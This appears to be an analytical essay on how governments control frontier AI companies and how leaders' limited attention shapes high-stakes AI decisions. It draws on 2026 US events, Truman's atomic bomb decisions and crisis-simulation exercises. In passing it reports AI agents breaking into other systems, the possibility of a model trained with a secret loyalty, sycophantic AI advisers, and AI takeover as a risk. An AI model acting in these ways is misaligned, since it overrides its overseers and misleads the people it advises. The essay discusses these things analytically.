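In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). MeriTalk reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk. This label, which the government normally reserves for firms connected to foreign adversaries, allows the Pentagon to stop contractors from using Claude in their military work.

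Hegseth had threatened both to apply the label and to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise national defence orders. Amodei objected that the threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was a danger to national security and using the Act implied that it was essential. Hegseth then applied the label instead of using the Act.

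Compulsion might not have worked. The act is most clearly suited to products a company already sells, so the government could probably use it to get computing time ahead of other customers. Making Anthropic train a version of Claude without its limits would be harder, because regulations under the act normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Courts have also restrained presidents in wartime, as in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had acted unlawfully by seizing the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Even if a court upheld an order against an AI company, the company's best researchers could resign.

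Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In August she ruled that this designation was unlawful retaliation against a critic of the government. Her final decision came almost six months after Hegseth's determination. Many of the AI leads that people worry about are shorter than that, but a court can act much sooner by issuing a temporary order, as Lin did.

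The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had hostile intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle.

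Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The government had already dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the special version of Claude after delivering it. The law firm worries that the same reasoning could apply to other contractors, such as a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

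The ruling makes it harder to adopt one safeguard against a coup, training models to refuse illegal orders, because a company that does this now risks losing its military business even if it has no bad motive. The government still has good reason to worry about a supplier's influence over its AI, since a company able to train a model to refuse certain orders might also be able to give it a secret loyalty. Congress could reduce this conflict by writing the limits into law, so that neither the company nor the defence secretary could set them alone.

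Excluding Anthropic gave the Pentagon little control over what the company built, and did not immediately end the military's use of Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used the models to support operations in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed. In November, Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

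The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and still buy comparable models from other American companies. It would have much less bargaining power against a company with the monopoly Davidson describes. The legal position could also change. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

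### Switching off a model

The government used a more direct power on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

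The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was an emergency. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Both sides had reason to favor their own account, and the government did not publish its evidence.

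The legal basis was uncertain too. Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence, and has often done so to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security. But using a model on an American server may not count as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, another problem is that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without identifying particular outputs that the law already controlled.

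Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days when Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

The episode is strong evidence that the American government can quickly stop a company from selling a model, even on doubtful legal grounds. A company with hundreds of millions of users is unlikely to defy such an order while it waits for a judge to rule. An informal request may then be enough to get other developers to comply. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

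The order is much weaker evidence that the government could control an intelligence explosion. As Anthropic described it, the order applied to foreign nationals, so the company's American employees could apparently have continued to use the models for AI research. Foreign employees could not, and Rozenshtein points out that they might have included people needed to fix the security problem. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint, but an order like this could not recall a model's weights if a developer had already published them.

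### The Chinese state and its developers

The Chinese government has more ways to direct its AI companies and less reason to fear that they will challenge it in court. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and many large companies have Communist Party committees. In 2021, a state-backed fund took a 1% stake and a board seat in an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Developers must also pass a government security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public.

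In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's share listing, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. The company's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech the previous month. Anthropic, by contrast, sued the American government, won one of its two cases and listed its shares while the Pentagon was still calling it a security risk.

Beijing's stronger control over companies lets it order a laboratory to share its models with the army, but it would also need a breakthrough and enough advanced chips, which it cannot obtain by order. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, after which neither the company nor the state can control those models.

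If China gained a decisive advantage, a few party leaders would probably decide how to use it. They would not need a coup, because they already hold formal power over the army, the courts and the companies. But they depend on millions of officials, soldiers and police officers to carry out their orders, and AI could reduce that dependence.

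## Why leaders' attention is considered a risk factor

If AI lets leaders depend on fewer people, fewer will be able to correct them. Reluctant soldiers and slow ministries sometimes give a leader time to reconsider a bad order. If machines carry out orders at once, much more depends on how well the leader understands a decision before making it.

Four decisions about a large lead in AI would probably reach a head of government, because a company or a single ministry lacks the authority to make them.

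| Decision | What the leader needs to know | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Race, pause or negotiate | Whether a lead would be decisive and whether the rival is racing | The rival's own crash programme |
| Take over or restrain a developer | Who could control its models and whether its staff would stay | The loss of researchers or of outside checks on the government |
| Respond to a rival's lead or sabotage | How good the intelligence is and how the rival would retaliate | An attack |
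| Use an advantage | Whether it is real and whether the AI is under control | Almost everything that follows |

### The argument about AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would force governments to make many important decisions in quick succession. Few people are alert to this possibility, so they write that many decision-makers are "likely to be blindsided" if the acceleration comes soon. A leader who starts learning about a subject only after the acceleration has begun may never catch up, because learning takes time.

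MacAskill and Moorhouse want to improve decision-making in general, because this would help with many dangers, including unforeseen ones. In Ord's terms, a leader's inattention would be a risk factor for preventive war, a coup and an AI takeover.

In GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer counts political leaders' lack of expertise among the reasons almost nobody governs AI. On Leicht's account in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, a sudden rush of attention could also be dangerous. He worries about the period between disruptive AGI and superintelligence, when he expects public pressure to make institutions receptive to drastic measures, some prudent and others potentially disastrous.

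No leader has yet had to decide what to do with a decisive lead in AI, so nobody can test these claims directly. The evidence comes from research on other decisions, and applying it to AI is an inference.

### Why attention runs short

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described the basic problem in his 1971 lecture *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". One of his examples was the US State Department, which planned to cope with floods of cables during crises by installing faster printers, although these would not help the officials who had to read the cables.

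Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner applied this idea to government in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). A government can work on thousands of issues at once because its departments divide them up. But the most important issues go to a few people at the top, who can consider only about one at a time. The government may leave an issue waiting for years while evidence builds up, then respond suddenly and on a very large scale. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in US federal spending, where most yearly changes were tiny but very large ones were much more common than a bell curve would predict.

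Suppose a president can spare ten hours a month for AI, and a major decision takes ten hours to understand. If one such decision comes up each month, the president can keep up. If progress becomes ten times faster and ten decisions come up each month, the president has only one hour for each. More staff can prepare better summaries, but the president still has only ten hours a month.

Leaders also have good reason to ignore most warnings. A commenter in *The 2028 Presidential Primaries Could Be Crucial for AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, points out that every successful American politician has met many groups convinced of their own cause and has learned to tune them out. A busy president cannot easily tell a correct warning about AI from the others.

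A leader who lacks time to study a problem has to rely more on existing beliefs. In *Leaders at War* (2011), Elizabeth Saunders found that American presidents took office with different beliefs about the causes of foreign threats, and that these beliefs shaped how they intervened abroad. John F. Kennedy thought that threats often grew out of other countries' domestic institutions, so he was more interested than Lyndon Johnson in changing those institutions. Johnson concentrated on outside aggression.

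In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis compared the backgrounds of more than 2,000 leaders. Those who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts. This correlation may not be causal, since countries expecting trouble may choose different kinds of leaders. Still, the two books give reason to think that different leaders in the same position might make different choices. Neither book covers AI, and no leader has experience with AI comparable to having seen combat.

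### Truman and the atomic bomb

Harry Truman became president when Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, three months before the first atomic test. As a senator, Truman had asked Secretary of War Henry Stimson about the secret project, but he dropped his inquiry when Stimson refused to explain it, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Stimson mentioned the bomb to him shortly after he took office, then waited until 24 April to request a proper meeting, writing that he had not wanted to add to the pressure on the new president. TIME's *Crossing the Moral Threshold* instead says Stimson waited because he and General Groves knew that the important choices had already been made.

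Stimson and Groves briefed Truman on 25 April 1945 for no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought a 23-page memorandum, dated 23 April, on the project's history, factories, secrecy and plans for using the bomb. He estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and expected the first to be ready around 1 August, with Japan as the target. Stimson brought three pages on the wider problem. He warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely and that uncontrolled atomic weapons might destroy modern civilisation.

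Reading both documents in 45 minutes would have left less than two minutes a page and no time for discussion. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, cites Groves's recollection that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Groves gave this account more than a decade later, and his later recollections were often self-serving. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes Truman as more engaged, asking many questions and understanding why the bomb mattered for diplomacy and the war. Both accounts could be right, since Truman could have grasped the bomb's importance in 45 minutes without learning exactly how the army planned to use it.

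Over the following weeks, committees narrowed the options. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects many of their records. In May, a group of officers and scientists looked for targets in urban areas more than three miles across. The Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired, then favoured a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses and recommended attacking without warning.

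Some people inside the project and the government proposed alternatives. A group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck recommended demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island. Four senior scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, supported early military use instead. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, wanted to give Japan a preliminary warning. Burr reports some evidence that Bard discussed this with Truman, but Bard later denied it, and the White House appointment logs support his denial. In July, Leó Szilárd circulated a petition to the president that about 68 scientists signed. Truman was already on his way to Europe and never saw it.

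Truman clearly intervened only once, when he agreed with Stimson to spare Kyoto, the old capital and the planners' first choice of target. On 25 July, he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson not to aim at women and children. Hiroshima had military facilities, but it was also a city of about 300,000 people. According to Wellerstein, as summarised in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026), Stimson had exaggerated the contrast between the two cities, and Truman sincerely believed that Hiroshima was a military base.

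Truman may not have expected a second attack so soon either. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July listed the first bomb of the type already tested as due around 6 August and the next around 24 August. It left out an untested uranium bomb that would also be ready in early August. American crews dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and one of the tested type on Nagasaki three days later.

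Stimson and General George Marshall approved the strike order. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had found no evidence from the time showing that Truman even saw it. Truman did write "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2" on a memo from Stimson, and his biographer David McCullough took this for the order to bomb. Not Even Past points out that the memo was about releasing a statement to the press.

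Truman became more involved after Nagasaki. On 10 August, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready, and Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to use the bomb without the president's express authority. The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

Historians disagree about how much Truman had decided before then. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States should use the bomb, while Robert Norris describes his decision as a choice not to override existing plans. Truman claimed full responsibility, and in a speech that December he called the decision the most terrible a man ever had to make. According to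 a first-person note at the Truman Library, he also suggested giving Japan a chance to surrender after the first test.

Wellerstein's claim that Truman misunderstood the target relies heavily on the journal entry. Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, have suggested that Truman may have deceived himself. Stimson's diary describes the conversation about Kyoto differently, saying it was about keeping Japan friendly after the war. Wellerstein accepts that his account is an interpretation and not definitive.

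The evidence that Truman had little part in the planning is strong, but more attention from him might not have changed the outcome. He wanted to end the war quickly, most of his advisers supported using the bomb, and he might have approved the attack on Hiroshima even if he had known exactly what it was. The best evidence that his attention mattered is that he took control of further attacks once he understood the results. Japan surrendered within days, so we cannot tell how many lives his taking control saved.

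### How a decision about AI could go wrong

A leader can decide by default, as Truman largely did. Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb* connects Truman's conduct to a study by the political scientist Warner Schilling, who argued that presidents prefer minimal decisions because these seem to keep more options open. But while a president waits, a project attracts money, staff and supporters, which make it harder to stop. A government that repeatedly postpones a decision on automated AI research lets companies continue that research at whatever pace they choose. With most technologies the government could reconsider in a year, but during an intelligence explosion that might be too late.

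A leader with little time may also adopt the view of the last person to give advice, because fewer people can reach the leader to disagree before the decision. Stimson used his access to Truman to save Kyoto, but a less scrupulous adviser could have used the same access to add a target. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials choose advisers partly for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. They add that AI advisers could be sycophantic, confirming what the user already believes.

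Leaders may also depend on an industry for the facts they need to regulate it. Truman learned about the bomb largely from Groves, whose job was to build it and get it ready for use. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by two researchers at Georgetown University, observes that policy leaders have often deferred to an overlapping community of AI experts made up of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. This is understandable because these experts know the most, but some of them profit from particular answers. Independent experts can check a company's claims, but when models improve every few weeks, the findings may be out of date before a leader reads them.

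Another danger is that a leader considers only one way of describing the problem. In January 1950, Truman met three senior officials for about seven minutes to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. He asked whether the Soviet Union could build one, and when they said it could, he decided to go ahead. His question was relevant, but it left out whether both countries might be safer if neither built the weapon. Describing AI as a race to be won can narrow a leader's decision in the same way. An interviewee in CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’* claims that governments know enough about superintelligence to want to race towards it, but not enough to see the danger. He offers this as a warning, without proof. If he is right, a little attention could be worse than none, because once a rival has responded by racing too, a leader who later sees the danger can no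 longer remove it by stopping alone.

Finally, leaders may have to improvise in a crisis. *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Progressive, argues that American state AI laws provide for continuing oversight but not for emergencies. It found no emergency institutions and no protocols for a crisis affecting all of society. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but their leaders would still have to decide what to say and do, and without prepared options they would have to choose among whatever their officials could think of in a few hours.

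### Why speed and irreversibility matter

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the effect of speed by imagining the last century running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days, would be over in 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". On the first day of the actual crisis, many of Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike, but he settled on a naval blockade after several days of argument. Americans learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons.

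AI would not necessarily shorten every crisis, because rival governments would still need time to exchange messages and consult their officials. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's other, more realistic comparison, the same century of technological change happens at its normal speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each new development and be under more pressure to act.

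Speed also affects whether a government can correct a mistake before its effects become permanent. Suppose a government makes ten major decisions about AI, and each has the same independent chance of being a serious mistake. The next table shows the chance that at least one mistake has permanent effects.

| Chance of a mistake in each decision | Government corrects 80% of mistakes in time | Government corrects 20% in time |
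|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% |

If careful attention cut the chance of a mistake from 10% to 5%, it would reduce the overall risk by about 9 percentage points in the first case and 23 in the second. The numbers are invented, and most serious mistakes would not be catastrophes. But the example shows why attention before a decision becomes more valuable when there is less chance to correct the decision afterwards.

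### Whether institutions and delegation can compensate

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) tested whether individual leaders, and not just institutions, affect economic growth by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths was close to random, so a change in growth afterwards was probably due to the change of leader. Growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats, but there was no clear effect for democratic leaders.

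This is good evidence that institutions can limit the damage one person does. It is less reassuring about a secret AI project or a decision that must be made within days, because legislators and courts can restrain a leader only if they know what is happening and have time to respond. Congress had very little influence over the use of the atomic bomb, since only a few members knew it existed.

Delegation can also work well. Presidents do not set interest rates, for example, and few economists think they should. But a central bank has a fairly clear goal, makes the same kind of decision many times and can see the results. A decision to race for superintelligence or attack a rival's data centre would be new, its results might be irreversible, and it would require judging which risks a country should take.

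In 1945, Truman's subordinates decided whether to attack a city as part of choosing a target, although it was also a moral and political question. Truman did not need to understand plutonium chemistry to take part in that decision. Marshall's note of 10 August reserved the next attack for the president in a single sentence. Delegation is safer when a leader has set the goal and the limits, and subordinates must consult the leader before crossing them, but the leader still has to know enough to set the right limits.

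### Inattention and informed disagreement

A leader might study the arguments about superintelligence and reject them. A Carnegie Endowment article (2023) argues that claims of imminent superintelligence are speculative and technically disputed, and warns that they could distract governments from AI's effects on democracy, privacy and jobs. A leader who weighed the evidence and agreed would have different priorities from MacAskill and Moorhouse, but would not be inattentive. If people who worry about superintelligence treated every disagreement as ignorance, no evidence could count against their argument.

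Three questions help to tell inattention from disagreement:

1. Did the leader examine real alternatives, including doing nothing?
2. Did the leader hear experts who disagreed, in their own words?
3. Did the leader return to the decision when important facts changed?

These questions concern how a leader decided, so someone can answer them without knowing who was right. The decision to bomb Hiroshima does badly on the first two, because Truman's subordinates, rather than Truman, considered the alternatives, and most of the dissent never reached him. It does better on the third, since he intervened after Nagasaki. Truman made the hydrogen bomb decision in a seven-minute meeting, but it does better on the first two questions than that suggests. A committee had studied the question for weeks, Oppenheimer and other scientific advisers had objected in writing, and David Lilienthal, one of the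 three officials in the room, expressed doubts. Truman may still have chosen badly, but the short meeting alone doesn't show that he was inattentive.

The third question is especially important for AI because the facts change quickly. A leader who concluded in 2023 that superintelligence was a distraction could reasonably still think so, but only after looking at what AI systems have learned to do since. Disagreement about timing is also not a good reason to have no plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that investment in technical talent, testing and monitoring would be useful even if transformative AI did not arrive until 2050. That argument is weaker for expensive measures such as a long pause, which should depend much more on when a leader expects transformative AI to arrive.

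A government can also pass the test by letting someone voice objections that have no chance of changing its decision. In the 1960s, the American official George Ball regularly argued against escalating the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who worked in the White House at the time, later wrote that Ball's colleagues had turned him into the official dissenter. They could listen to him, feel they had been fair and carry on. A better test is whether an objection could have changed the decision.

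Secrecy makes all three questions harder to answer while a decision is still open. Historians had to wait decades for many of the diaries and memos that show what Truman knew in 1945, and they still disagree about what he understood.

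## What is known about how leaders understand and decide on AI

Most of the evidence on how today's leaders think about AI is indirect. Researchers can count legislators' public statements about AI, or observe what officials do in a simulated crisis. The evidence on the American decisions of 2026 includes official documents, public remarks and a good deal of reporting, much of it from anonymous sources.

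### What legislators say about AGI

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post, covers every member of the US Congress. One AI model searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model used those statements to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about risks to humanity, and how much they focused on China. Roughly 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously. For 151 members, the search found no substantial quotations about AI.

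The post lists 21 members who took AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Awareness of AGI was therefore similar in both parties, but the members' worries differed more by party. Seven talked mainly or only about losing a race with China, and six of those were Republicans. Teaching legislators about AGI could therefore as easily lead a government to race harder as to be more careful.

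Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training. Bill Foster programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. This may mean that people who understand the technology fear it, as the post suggests, but three people are a very small sample.

The scores are noisy, although spot checks of the quotations turned up few errors. A bigger problem is that public statements may not reflect what politicians believe. A commenter who works in policy warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

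A French advocate for AI regulation gives a higher figure of 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The figure is probably higher partly because members can discuss AGI without taking it seriously. The advocate also writes that the number doubles about every five and a half months, but this cannot be true of the whole period, because at that rate five members in early 2023 would have grown to more than the total membership of Congress by mid-2026. On either count, more than nine in ten members had not publicly engaged with the subject.

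Politicians who discuss AGI do not all engage with it equally well, as a House hearing in June 2025 shows. According to the transcript (US Congress, 2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, described its robot army as a form of AGI, and said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". The evidence Ó hÉigeartaigh examined that year did not support this claim about China. Other members asked better questions. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda asking whether any state, including the United States, might lose control of its own AI.

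Congress's attention has also come and gone. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed forums on AI, and he and his colleagues invited every senator. According to a US Senate report, more than 150 experts took part. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* claims that Congress then paid little attention until Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026, by which time many of the advances senators had heard about were obsolete. Raw Story is a partisan outlet, but its account fits the long neglect and sudden bursts of attention that Jones and Baumgartner found in government generally.

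One such burst came in September 2026. Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. A week later, unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. According to IAPP's account of the Semafor report, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. If so, his resignation influenced the senators more than years of published research had.

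Surveys could show what officials think but do not say publicly. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023, and many said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. But local officials do not decide whether the United States races China on AI, and both surveys predate most of the systems that matter now.

### What players do in simulated crises

Since 2024, RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players respond to a crisis caused by very advanced AI. The players include policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Rich Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per run.

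*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran four times. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises an American president in a crisis, and had to recommend a response for the whole government.

The result most relevant to leaders' attention comes from another scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

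Believing that a lead could be decisive may itself make officials deliberate less. If they think they have only weeks, the reviews and meetings that might reveal a mistake seem optional. The players who wanted to hurry may have been right, since a government that really had only weeks might be justified in skipping some procedures. But an official who overestimated the value of a lead would feel the same urgency.

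Players also needed tools that a government cannot create during a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a scenario about AI and biological threats, lists capabilities the United States should have ready. These include ways to monitor the spread of dangerous AI, better biological surveillance and early warning, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. It also proposes playbooks for using them.

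In Intelligence Rising, a game developed from 2018 onwards, players act as governments such as the United States and China, and as companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play. International agreements often emerged, but they were hard to make robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

### How far an exercise can stand for a real decision

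Designers decide what is true in an exercise, so players in a "Day After AGI" scenario do not have to judge whether AGI is possible or whether a company is exaggerating. Those judgments may be the hardest part of a real decision. Some designers also want to change the players' minds. One stated purpose of CSER's *Intelligence Rising* is to make radically transformative AI, and its risks, "feel more plausible" to government and corporate policy teams. If players leave more worried, the game may have worked as intended without revealing much about how leaders would behave.

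The assumptions can also determine who wins. A participant in two games from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that in one, the rules made the US government unusually competent and very afraid of AI, and the human players won easily by agreeing to a pause. In the other, China had those qualities instead and the AI won easily, which the participant attributed partly to China having less leverage.

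Unlike leaders, players lose nothing if they choose badly, and they have no donors, voters or cabinet rivals. They have also usually volunteered because the subject interests them.

For the argument about attention, the most important limitation of the RAND exercises is that every participant has set aside two hours for AGI, whereas Truman's first full briefing on the atomic bomb lasted at most 45 minutes. The exercises cannot reproduce a warning that never reaches the leader, or one that arrives while the leader is dealing with a war and a budget crisis, so they probably make decisions look better than they would be.

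Exercises are more reliable at showing which options a government lacks. If 13 well-informed people spend two hours on a crisis and cannot find an agency able to carry out their preferred response, a president with less time probably could not either. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and exercises can support little more than that.

### From the Mythos warning to the June order

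The American decisions of 2026 are better evidence because the people making them had real power. The most detailed account, The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, is by Bloomberg reporters who relied heavily on anonymous sources.

According to some of these people, Trump asked about the dangers of AI before he returned to office. In June 2024, OpenAI's Greg Brockman showed him an early version of the company's Sora video generator, and they used it to picture a golf course on the moon. Trump then asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him, which was a good question about a threat he could easily imagine.

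In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding unknown software flaws that the company could share it only with trusted partners. Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted stronger safeguards, and Bessent called in the heads of large Wall Street firms to discuss their exposure. Science adviser Michael Kratsios and former AI adviser David Sacks agreed with the technology industry that regulation could stifle innovation.

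Early drafts of an executive order would have forced companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. Some officials, including Vice President JD Vance, had suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose information. Late in the drafting, Sacks called Trump to stop a version that Sacks considered too restrictive. Trump dropped it and told reporters in mid-May that he thought it "could have been a blocker".

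On 2 June, Trump signed a compromise order that lets the government review new models up to 30 days before release, but only if companies choose to share them. It also encourages the leading companies to work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access.

The order settled the argument only briefly. Within weeks, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI then reportedly treated the voluntary order as mandatory. Bessent also helped to plan an independent regulator for AI models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. In September the plan was still being drafted.

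### The September statements and the accord

By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and some executives were calling for slower development. On 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied. He said he was concerned that the United States would be in a very bad position if it did not "win AI". He estimated the American lead over China at about a year.

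Trump's own Council of Economic Advisers, however, had reported earlier in the year that the two countries' best models were relatively close in performance. A president who believes in a one-year lead has more room for safety precautions than one who believes in a lead of a few weeks, yet Trump treated the lead as a reason not to slow down.

Two days later, Amodei published his call to slow the pace of development. He wrote that the most effective way was to regulate every American frontier company, because that would include those unwilling to cooperate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his call. Trump blamed such concerns on "negative forces" and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

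On 29 September, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, a direct response to the summer's break-ins. The document is one page long and carries no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

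Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance used the occasion to defend working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to the anonymous accounts, he had been among those willing to consider compulsion before work on the June order was fully under way. He may have changed his mind or been defending a decision he had argued against.

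The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Commentators mostly treated this as a joke or a branding exercise. It could cause confusion, because officials who have to use the word for every chatbot have no clear name left for superintelligence itself. Someone hearing a briefing on the risks of superintelligence could then think it was about customer service software.

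### The Super Intelligence Force

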